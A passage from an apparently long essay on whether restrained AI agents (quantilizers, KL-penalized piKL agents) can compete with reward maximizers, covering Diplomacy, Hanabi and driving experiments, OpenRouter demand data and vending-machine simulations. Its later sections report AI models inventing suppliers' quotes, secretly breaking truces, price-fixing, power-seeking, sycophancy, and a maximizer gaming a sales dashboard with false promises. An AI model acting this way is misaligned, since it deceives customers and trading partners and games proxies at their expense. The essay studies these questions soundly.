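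To see why in a simpler case, suppose two cyclists approach each other on a narrow path and pass safely if both keep right or both keep left. People keep right 95 per cent of the time. Two copies of an agent that learn together could settle on either side. If they settle on the left, they always pass each other safely but pass people safely only 5 per cent of the time. An imitator that copies people exactly succeeds with them 90.5 per cent of the time. An agent that maximizes its success with people always keeps right and succeeds 95 per cent of the time, and a piKL agent with λ = 0.1 does practically the same.

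The human data matters in this example because it shows which side other people will use. Once an agent knows this, it gains nothing further by restraining its own choices. In two-player zero-sum games such as chess, the agent can play safely without this information, because an equilibrium strategy guarantees at least the fair result on average, whatever conventions the opponent follows.

### The Diplodocus tournament

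Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, separated the use of human data to model other players from its use to constrain the agent's own moves. Their agent, Diplodocus, learned by self-play, with piKL in place of DORA's search. It modeled the other players as having different values of λ, with some staying close to human habits and others mostly maximizing reward. For its own moves, it used λ = 0.0001 on every turn except the first, where it used 0.01 to vary its openings.

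A λ of 0.0001 is far too small to keep Diplodocus from choosing a clearly better move. It was therefore close to a maximizer in its own play, choosing among orders proposed by a network that had learned partly from human-like players.

The two versions of Diplodocus differed only in training. Diplodocus-High trained with λ values of 0.01 and 0.1, and Diplodocus-Low with 0.0001 and 0.1. The tournament had 200 games and 62 human participants, from beginners to experts. Each game had six humans and one of four agents, and each agent played 50 games. All players were anonymous, and the humans knew that one player was an AI but not which one. The last column gives results from separate games among AI agents.

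| Agent | Restraint during training | Score against humans | Elo rank, of 43 | Score among AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Moderate to heavy | 27% ± 4 | 1 | 28% ± 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | Very light to heavy | 26% ± 4 | 3 | 29% ± 1 |
| BRBot | None, against imitators of humans | 23% ± 4 | 6 | 18% ± 1 |
| DORA | None, and no human data | 13% ± 3 | 32 | 13% ± 1 |

The ranking includes only participants who played at least five games. The person who came second averaged 25 per cent over 13 games, so the tournament doesn't establish that Diplodocus is better than the best humans, as Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge.

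DORA was weak compared with the other agents but not with the human players. Scores in each game add up to 100 per cent, and the four agents averaged about 22 per cent, which leaves an average of 13 per cent for each human seat. DORA's design was superhuman in the two-player game but average in this one, which requires allies. Three experts who later reviewed anonymized games criticized DORA for starting unnecessary fights and failing to cooperate with neighbours.

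BRBot is the most useful comparison for judging restraint because it maximizes its score assuming that everyone else plays exactly like the imitation network. Diplodocus-High beat it by 4 points, but the standard error of that difference is 5.7 points, and confirming a true gap of 4 points would take about 400 games per agent. In the pool of AI agents the gap was much clearer, at 10 points, but five of the eight reference agents used the same kind of search as Diplodocus, so their play probably resembled what Diplodocus had trained against.

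Bakhtin and colleagues think BRBot learned to exploit blunders that the imitation network makes but real people seldom make. If so, Diplodocus did better because it had a more accurate model of its opponents, and restraint in its own play contributed little.

Restraint during training had a larger effect. The agent DNVI started self-play from the human-trained networks but had no penalty to keep it near them. It scored 15 per cent among the AI agents, 13 percentage points less than Diplodocus-High. The two also used different search methods during play, but DNVI still scored far lower against six human-like opponents when every agent used the same search. Its predictions of human moves also got worse as training continued.

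The two versions of Diplodocus were trained with different penalty strengths but showed no detectable difference in performance. Adding the new search to networks trained only by imitation also brought little or no improvement. The gain came from training and searching with the same model of human players.

### When the agent's estimates are unreliable

A penalty can also improve play by keeping the agent in situations it can evaluate accurately. Jacob and colleagues found evidence of this in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which each player sees everyone's cards except their own. Their agents used a network trained on games between imitators to estimate the hidden cards, and its estimates may get worse as play becomes less like those games.

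The table shows average scores over 4,000 two-player games when the agents always took their top-rated action. In the middle column, one player searched and the other imitated humans. Because λ is measured in game points and estimated payoffs can range from −25 to 25, a λ of 0.5 is comparable to 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| λ | One player searches | Both players search |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 22.78 | 19.98 |
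| 0.5 | 23.07 | 23.72 |
| 1 | 22.76 | 23.39 |
| 2 | 22.41 | 22.93 |
| 5 | 21.91 | 22.36 |
| 10 | 21.45 | 21.98 |
| Both imitate | 19.72 | 19.72 |

With one player searching, a light penalty added 0.29 points. But when exact calculations replaced the network's estimates of the hidden cards, unpenalized search scored 23.49, more than any penalized agent in that setting. The exact calculations removed the errors that had made the penalty useful, as a verifiable reward does.

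When both players searched, the penalty raised the score by as much as 3.74 points. Each player assumed that the other would imitate humans, and the penalty kept that assumption roughly true by serving as a shared convention. Without the penalty, both agents departed from that convention.

Hanabi also provides a rare measurement of performance under restraint about as strong as a quantilizer's. If the agents pick actions at random from their policies, λ = 10 lets the odds of one action against another rise by at most a factor of 148 per move, not far from a 0.01-quantilizer's cap of 100. Two such agents averaged 15.2 points, compared with 20.2 for a pair without a penalty and 8.8 for a pair of imitators. The restrained pair achieved 56 per cent of the unpenalized pair's improvement over imitation.

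### How an opponent can exploit restraint

None of these experiments included an opponent trained specifically to beat the restrained agent. A penalty kick illustrates what such an opponent could do. The goalkeeper must dive left or right as the striker shoots, and saves every shot on the side they choose. The goalkeeper's best strategy is to choose each side half the time, which saves 50 per cent of shots whatever the striker does. Suppose human goalkeepers dive right 80 per cent of the time, and piKL trains a goalkeeper with this reference policy against a striker whose reference policy is to shoot to each side equally often. A new striker then studies the trained goalkeeper and always shoots left.

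| Goalkeeper | Dives right | Saves against the new striker |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| λ = 0.1 | 51.3% | 48.7% |
| λ = 0.3 | 59.4% | 40.6% |
| λ = 1 | 75.7% | 24.3% |
| Imitates humans | 80.0% | 20.0% |

Jacob and colleagues prove that in any two-player zero-sum game, once two piKL players have settled on their policies, neither can gain more than λ ln(1/p) by changing its own. Here p is the probability the reference policy gives to that player's least likely option. This limit has the same form as the earlier one on how much reward can be lost to a KL penalty. If p is one in 10,000 and payoffs run from 0 to 1, the limit is 0.009 for λ = 0.001 but 0.92, nearly the full range of payoffs, for λ = 0.1. In their simulations of Colonel Blotto, a game in which players divide coins among battlefields, agents also became more exploitable as λ increased.

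There is no such guarantee for seven-player Diplomacy. The tournament's anonymity also protected Diplodocus, since nobody could recognize it across games and learn its habits. One of the expert reviewers found Diplodocus-Low's reasons for changing alliances quite predictable and called that "potentially exploitable". A commercial rival could study a product over thousands of interactions, so these results may understate how much predictability would hurt a restrained agent.

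### Penalties in driving, and what the reference policy protects

Researchers have applied the same idea to simulated driving, where an agent also has to fit in with human conventions. *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning* (2024) trained its reference policy on 200 traffic scenarios, about 30 minutes of driving. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) combines a similar penalty with 20 billion steps of self-play.

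The 2026 method measures KL divergence in the opposite direction from piKL, as KL(τ‖π), which averages over the human drivers' actions instead of the agent's. The tree search used for chess and Go also uses this direction. Suppose human drivers never make a certain manoeuvre, and the agent makes it 1 per cent of the time but otherwise drives exactly as they do. The divergence is infinite in piKL's direction and only 0.01 nats in the other. This penalty discourages an agent from abandoning things that people do, which helps keep it compatible with them, but barely discourages new and possibly dangerous actions.

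Even piKL's reference policies weren't designed for safety. They copy ordinary competitive play, and Diplomacy players often attack their allies when they benefit from it, so a penalty for departing from such play doesn't discourage betrayal. A reference policy that excluded harmful but effective moves could reduce performance more than these experiments found, because the agent would lose some of the moves that help people win.

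## Whether gaps of this size decide market outcomes

In a market, buyers decide which sellers succeed. No known study has offered buyers a choice between a mild optimizer and a maximizer, so the best available evidence is how buyers respond to differences in quality and price. Most of this evidence comes from developers who buy access to language models, and it suggests that trailing by a point or two seldom drives a seller out of the market. A gap of that size matters much more when agents compete directly for the same prize, or when the weaker agent falls just short of what a job requires.

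### Three rules for turning quality into sales

In the earlier example of the shop that handles complaints about late parcels, the maximizer earns 70 points of true reward and the 0.1-quantilizer earns 67.5 once the shop blocks the false promise. Suppose many similar shops have to choose between the maximizer and one rival at the same price.

If the winner takes all, every shop buys the better product, however small its lead.

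Sales may instead rise smoothly with quality, because shops have different tastes and imperfect information. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), a study of AI agents that set prices, uses a standard formula for this, the logit, in which each seller's sales are proportional to exp((a − p)/μ), where a is the product's quality and p is its price. The larger μ is, the fewer buyers respond to a given difference. If a 10-point lead in quality splits sales 60 to 40, μ is about 24.7 points. A 2.5-point lead then multiplies the odds of a sale by exp(2.5/24.7), or 1.11, and gives the maximizer 53 per cent of sales.

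Under a pass mark, a shop chooses at random among the products that are good enough. The table gives the maximizer's share of sales against three rivals.

| Rival's quality (maximizer: 70) | Winner takes all | Smooth rule | Every shop requires 60 | Requirements spread evenly from 40 to 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 69 | 100% | 51% | 50% | 52% |
| 67.5 (the 0.1-quantilizer) | 100% | 53% | 50% | 54% |
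| 50 (about the level of the staff) | 100% | 69% | 100% | 83% |

If every shop required 68 instead of 60, the quantilizer would have no sales. With a single pass mark, a small gap either has no effect on sales or eliminates them. When shops' requirements vary widely, the results are much like those of the smooth rule.

A winner-takes-all market also requires buyers to know which product is better. In the main comparison by Han and colleagues, the model with a small KL penalty scored 0.6 points lower than the one without. If the two models' errors were independent, a buyer who tested each model on 1,000 random problems would pick the better one only about 61 per cent of the time. Picking it 99 per cent of the time would take about 75,000 problems per model.

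A small difference in sales can still make a large difference in profit when most costs are fixed. Suppose total sales are 100, and each of two sellers spends 45 on developing its model and almost nothing on serving customers. If a one-point lead in quality gives one seller 51 per cent of sales, that seller makes a profit of 6, which is 50 per cent more than the other's 4.

### Compounding

Firms that reinvest their profits can turn a small advantage into a large one. If two firms start at the same size and grow by 10 and 9.5 per cent a period, the faster one is about 1.6 times as large after 100 periods. If the slower one grows by only 5 per cent, the faster one is about 105 times as large.

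These ratios assume that the same firm always grows faster. If chance instead decides every five periods which firm has the higher rate, a lead of one standard deviation after 100 periods is a ratio of only 1.1 for growth rates of 10 and 9.5 per cent, and 2.8 for rates of 10 and 5 per cent. Ordinary rivalry between developers may resemble this, because a firm that is behind can still release the next leading model. A firm committed to restraint has a lasting handicap, so the original calculation fits it better.

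Accidents can cancel the faster firm's advantage. If it has a 0.66 per cent chance each period of losing half its value, or about one such accident every 150 periods, its long-run growth rate falls to that of the firm growing at 9.5 per cent. To cancel its advantage over a firm growing at 5 per cent, the accident would have to happen about once every 15 periods. Restraint that lowers growth by half a point could therefore make up for that loss by preventing rare disasters, but restraint that lowers it by five points would have to prevent frequent ones.

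### How buyers respond to price and quality

Much of the evidence on demand comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can use hundreds of language models and pay by the token. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues caution in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (2025) that OpenRouter's customers are disproportionately young firms and start-ups, so they also used data from Microsoft's cloud service, Azure.

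They first measured the response to price when the model stays the same. Many companies host the same open models, whose weights anyone can download, at different prices. When a host's price was 1 per cent lower, its usage was about 1.11 per cent higher. At that rate, a host that cut its price by 10 per cent would sell about 12 per cent more. Even when hosts sell the same model, the cheapest does not win all the business, although hosts also differ in speed and reliability. OpenRouter's software chooses the host for some requests, partly by price, so the buyers themselves may be less sensitive to price than this estimate suggests.

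Buyers also care about more than price and benchmark scores. Open models cost about 87 per cent less than closed models with the same score on an index of benchmark results. Closed models still supplied most of the tokens throughout 2025, though they would have had almost no customers if nothing else mattered. The share of open models rose from about 25 per cent in January to 45 per cent in August and fell back to 25 per cent by December. Demirer and colleagues suggest that the index may miss real differences in capability, or that buyers may worry about the reputation, privacy and support of open models. A restrained product might also gain customers if buyers trusted it more, but the data don't test this.

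A model that scores one point higher on the 100-point index costs about 4 per cent more on average. A restrained product that scored one point lower might therefore need a 4 per cent discount. The discount would cut profit by 40 per cent for a firm with a 10 per cent margin and by 8 per cent for one with a 50 per cent margin. The 4 per cent figure is a rough guide, because it is a correlation and the scores alone explain only 10 per cent of the variation in prices.

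Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025), in *State of AI*, compared different models on OpenRouter and found that a 10 per cent lower price went with only 0.5 to 0.7 per cent more usage. They take this as a sign that demand depends little on price. But better models usually cost more and attract more users, which hides some of the effect of price. The comparison between hosts of the same model is more reliable because it holds model quality constant.

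### Most buyers don't use the best model

In December 2025, the best model on OpenRouter scored above 70 on the benchmark index that Demirer and colleagues used. The median token came from a model that scored 44, and 90 per cent of tokens came from models that scored about 60 or less. The average score was 51 for programming and 32 for translation. For many jobs, buyers evidently don't think the best model is worth its higher price.

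This pattern fits a pass mark that rises over time. The median score of the models in use had been 30 in January 2025. asator's *LLMs werden radikal billiger* quotes the later journal version of the Demirer study, which concludes that firms respond to falling prices by buying more capable models as well as cheaper ones. A restrained model that is good enough this year may therefore fall short next year unless it improves.

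Some markets open up only when a model passes a certain level, and open models were good enough for roleplay and casual chat long before they were good enough for the more lucrative coding market. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) say in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that no one used DeepSeek's R1 model for economically valuable work in early 2025. They think newer open models such as GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks behind Anthropic's fast revenue growth. The claim about R1 is probably exaggerated, but it broadly fits data from Aubakirova and colleagues, in which roleplay and casual chat often made up more than two thirds of the usage of DeepSeek's models.

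A seller can also keep many users and still lose most of the revenue. By late 2025, open models supplied about a third of the tokens on OpenRouter. If they cost 87 per cent less per token than closed models, they earned about 6 per cent of the revenue. Toulouse School of Economics' *How should AI be priced?* models a market in which users with low-value tasks switch to a cheap open model while users with high-value tasks stay with a premium one. If buyers of a restrained agent behaved the same way, the seller would lose its most profitable customers first.

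### Whether customers follow the leader

The technical lead changes hands too often for most buyers to follow it. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4 topped Epoch's index of overall capability for about a year after its release in March 2023. Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that by mid-2026 the lead had changed hands 17 times and the median lead had lasted about seven weeks.

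Sales rankings change quickly for individual models but slowly for the companies that make them. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) measures how many of the top ten by spending on OpenRouter were still in the top ten some weeks later, averaged over the 90 days to April 2026.

| Time elapsed | Models still in the top ten | Makers still in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 70% | 92% |
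| 8 weeks | 50% | 87% |
| 12 weeks | 35% | 80% |

A maker that loses the technical lead therefore usually remains a major seller. It may still lose revenue, since a fall from first place to tenth doesn't show in these figures.

Demirer and colleagues compared usage of existing models before and after new releases. After Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, usage of its predecessor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fell by nearly as much as usage of the new model rose. Usage of OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash hardly changed. Some other successful releases seemed to attract new usage without displacing any existing model. These comparisons cover only about 20 days on either side of a release and have no control group, so they could miss slower switching between makers.

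Many OpenRouter users kept using older models even though switching there is easy. MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don’t Tell Us* suggests that testing a new model may cost more than it appears to, or that developers have built their applications around a particular model. In the Azure data for mid-2025, about half of firms used only one model in a given month, and most of the others sent more than 90 per cent of their usage to one model.

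This loyalty has limits. Aubakirova and colleagues grouped users by the month they first tried a model. Even in the most loyal groups, early users of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet, only about 40 per cent were still using the model after five months. Datasaur's *The AI Model Market Is Becoming a Rental Market* (2026) describes OpenAI and Anthropic trading places in market share among businesses within weeks. Datasaur sells AI software and has an interest in claiming that businesses switch easily.

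AI developers can also gain market share without having the best model. In August 2025, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a fast and cheap coding model, and took substantial share from Google and Anthropic. Total usage was growing quickly, so those two companies could lose share without losing customers.

The market as a whole has become less concentrated. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) reports that the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of squared market shares in per cent, fell from 4,558 to 2,086 over three years, equivalent to a change from about two equal firms to about five. The index would be 10,000 if the best model took every sale. Demirer and colleagues found that individual uses are more concentrated, with an index near 8,000 for translation and between 3,000 and 5,000 for programming. A small advantage in one kind of work may therefore bring a large share of that work but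 not of the whole market.

Most successful AI companies are thus usually slightly behind the leader. Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026 the best open models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on its index, which is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Open models have kept many users despite a disadvantage similar to the one a restrained model would have, but their prices are much lower. A company selling a restrained model at full price would need another way to attract users.

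### Agents that run competing businesses

Simulated businesses measure profit directly. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a test by Andon Labs in which an AI agent runs a vending-machine business for a simulated year. The agent sets prices, manages stock and negotiates with suppliers, some of whom try to cheat it. According to Futurism, Claude Opus 4.6 turned $500 into an average of just over $8,000 in early 2026, and Gemini 3 Pro ended with just under $5,500. Differences between models can have large effects on profit over a long task.

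In the Arena version, several agents run machines at the same location and compete for customers. TechFeed covers a contest between three models.

| Agent | Final balance | Truces broken over all runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | about $7,400 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | about $7,000 | 11 |
| Kimi K3 | about $3,200 | 1 |

Opus 5 was the most aggressive but didn't win. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that the model invented competitors' quotes when negotiating with suppliers and paid customers only $8.54 in refunds over six runs. Sol paid $655. That is about $109 per run, or 1.5 per cent of its final balance, so treating customers fairly cost little in this simulation, at least in refunds.

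The contest is still weak evidence that a restrained agent can compete. Sol's lead of about $400 over Opus 5 could be chance, since there were only six runs. Sol may also have profited from Opus 5's aggression. Opus 5 broke an agreement with Kimi K3 and didn't tell it for a week, during which Opus 5 and Sol both undercut Kimi K3's prices. More importantly, none of the three is a mild optimizer. Each tried to finish with as much money as possible, and Sol used fewer of the tactics that people object to.

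Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found no sign of the deceptive and power-seeking behaviour seen in earlier Claude models, and less price-fixing. But Opus 4.8 also performed worse, both alone and in the Arena. Honesty may have reduced its profits, but the model also differed from earlier ones in many other ways. For example, it may have been easier for dishonest suppliers to exploit. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) then reported that the next model tested, Claude Fable 5, had gone back towards the earlier behaviour. Without two versions of one model that differ only in restraint, we can't separate the effect of good behaviour on profits from the effect of skill.

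### Agents that shop for customers

*Magentic Marketplace* (2025) is a simulated market in which AI agents buy meals and building services for customers from agents that represent businesses. A purchase has to include every item and amenity the customer wants. The customer's gain is

value × fit − price,

where fit is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 otherwise, and value is twice the average price of the items requested. Suppose the average price is $20, so the value is $40. An agent that buys a suitable meal at $20 gains $20 for its customer, and one that finds a suitable meal at $18 gains $22. An agent that pays $18 for an unsuitable meal loses $18. Meeting the requirements is worth far more than finding the last small saving.

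When the simulation gave each agent the three best-matching businesses, the proprietary models GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the best possible result, and two small open models, GPT-OSS-20b and Qwen3-4b, did nearly as well. When agents had to search for the businesses themselves, the open models' results dropped noticeably. The same difference in ability therefore mattered more when the good options were hidden among poor ones than when they were easy to find.

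Customers' total gains also fell as the number of search results increased. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they saw, though Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted every business in the results. The agents that contacted only a few behaved somewhat like satisficers, although nobody had set them an aspiration level. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may search better. A buyer that stops after a few acceptable offers also gives sellers less reason to compete for tiny advantages.

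### When buyers see only the proxy

All three market rules assume that buyers respond to true quality. With the false promise still available, the shop's maximizer scores 95 on the sales dashboard and the 0.1-quantilizer scores 73.5, but their true results are 10 and 62.2. Under the smooth rule used earlier, shops that know only the dashboard scores would choose the maximizer 71 per cent of the time, while shops that know the true results would choose it 11 per cent of the time.

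If shops can switch freely, the quantilizer overtakes the maximizer once about 34 per cent of them know the true results. If 10 per cent of the uninformed shops learn these results each month, the maximizer stays ahead for about four months, which is longer than a typical model now leads on capability. The maximizer's seller could earn most of the available profit and release a new version before its reputation suffered.

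OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, is an example of a product that did well on the proxy. The company released the update on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later because the model flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The update had looked good in automated tests, and the small number of users who tried it before the full release seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway.

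The overoptimized model passed the checks OpenAI used to decide on its release, then failed within days of wider use. Users could easily notice the flattery and share examples of it, and OpenAI could replace the model for everyone at once. A model with a less obvious fault, such as giving slightly overconfident financial advice, could have stayed on sale much longer. The episode also doesn't show how customers would have responded, since OpenAI withdrew the update before many of them had time to leave.

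### Reasons to think that small gaps are decisive

A small difference in average performance can matter a lot in direct competition. A trading agent that values a share only a fraction of a per cent more accurately than another can still take the profitable side of most trades between them. Pricing works similarly. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) points out that sellers have a reason to adopt language models for pricing only if the models do well against standard pricing algorithms. A restrained pricing agent would have to compete with those algorithms every day, and its owner could see the result in the accounts.

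Automated buying could make other markets more like this. People keep using an older model because testing a new one takes time. Software that continually tested every model and sent each request to the best one would remove much of the protection this gives older models. OpenRouter already chooses automatically between hosts of the same model. If buyers let software choose between models too, a model could win most of the requests with a lead that no human would notice.

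Aubakirova and colleagues argue that the first model to solve an important problem gains unusually loyal users, because developers build their systems around it. If a restrained model reached the same level two months later, the best customers might already have committed to a rival. The size of this advantage is uncertain, because the evidence comes from a handful of user groups selected because they stayed loyal. But combined with fixed costs and reinvestment, it could plausibly make a brief lead last.

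The gap may not stay small either. In theory, a quantilizer with a fixed limit on total risk gives up a growing share of the maximizer's gain as tasks get longer, and far more when payoffs are heavy-tailed. In Diplomacy, a heavy penalty for unusual moves halved the agent's score.

### Reasons to think that they are not

Products often differ in price and speed by much more than the performance gaps measured in most language-model experiments. Demirer and colleagues found that prices varied by up to a factor of 100 at nearly any given benchmark score. Some hosts ran the same open model more than five times as fast as others. With differences this large, a buyer is unlikely to notice a one-point loss in accuracy, let alone switch suppliers because of it.

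Sellers can also compensate for a small performance loss by lowering the price, improving the product's design or training the model on better data. The 17 changes in the technical lead show how quickly ordinary progress can outweigh a small deficit. A maximizer's developer can make the same improvements, so the handicap remains, but it is only one of many things that determine who leads in any given month.

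Restraint may even be profitable where customers bear the losses from an agent's mistakes. A shop that has had to apologize for refunds its agent promised but never paid may prefer an agent that scores 2.5 points lower but rarely makes such promises. The shop would need a way to verify the difference before buying, such as an independent test or a guarantee backed by the seller's money, because otherwise the seller of a maximizer could claim the same reliability.

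The two arguments differ mainly on how much restraint a product needs. A penalty that lowers accuracy by only a point is commercially tolerable in most markets but gives little protection against extreme behaviour. The demand evidence is much less informative about a penalty strong enough to limit an agent the way a quantilizer does, because such a penalty could stop the agent from solving hard problems at all.

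### Which tasks reward the last bit of performance

The table sorts tasks by the market rule that seems to fit them best. The assignments are judgements based on the evidence above, since no study has measured the rule for each task.

| Task | How quality turns into sales or profit | Likely effect of a small gap |
|---|---|---|
| Trading, bidding and setting prices against rivals | Close to winner takes all | Can decide most contests |
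| Searching for inventions or rare investments | The best find earns most of the value | Large, and restraint is unlikely to leave only a small gap |
| Coding and research at the limit of current ability | A high pass mark that few models reach | Total if restraint keeps the agent below the mark, otherwise small |
| General assistants for office work | Share rises smoothly with quality | A few per cent of sales, and possibly more of the profit |
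| Translation, routine documents and simple customer service | A low pass mark | Little, because price and speed matter more |
| Work in which a rare mistake is very expensive | Average quality minus the cost of accidents | Favours restraint if buyers can verify the lower risk |

Programming is the most important uncertain case, because it accounts for nearly half of recent usage on OpenRouter and its buyers choose more capable models than most other buyers do. Many suppliers already offer adequate models for routine programming, so a slightly weaker agent could still sell there. But a company that wants an agent to finish a difficult project alone may have only one or two models to choose from.

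Tasks also move down the table as models improve. The price of GPT-4-level ability fell about a thousandfold in two years, and many sellers now offer it. A restrained agent could enter each market once the required ability had become common, but usually after the first sellers had taken the highest profits.
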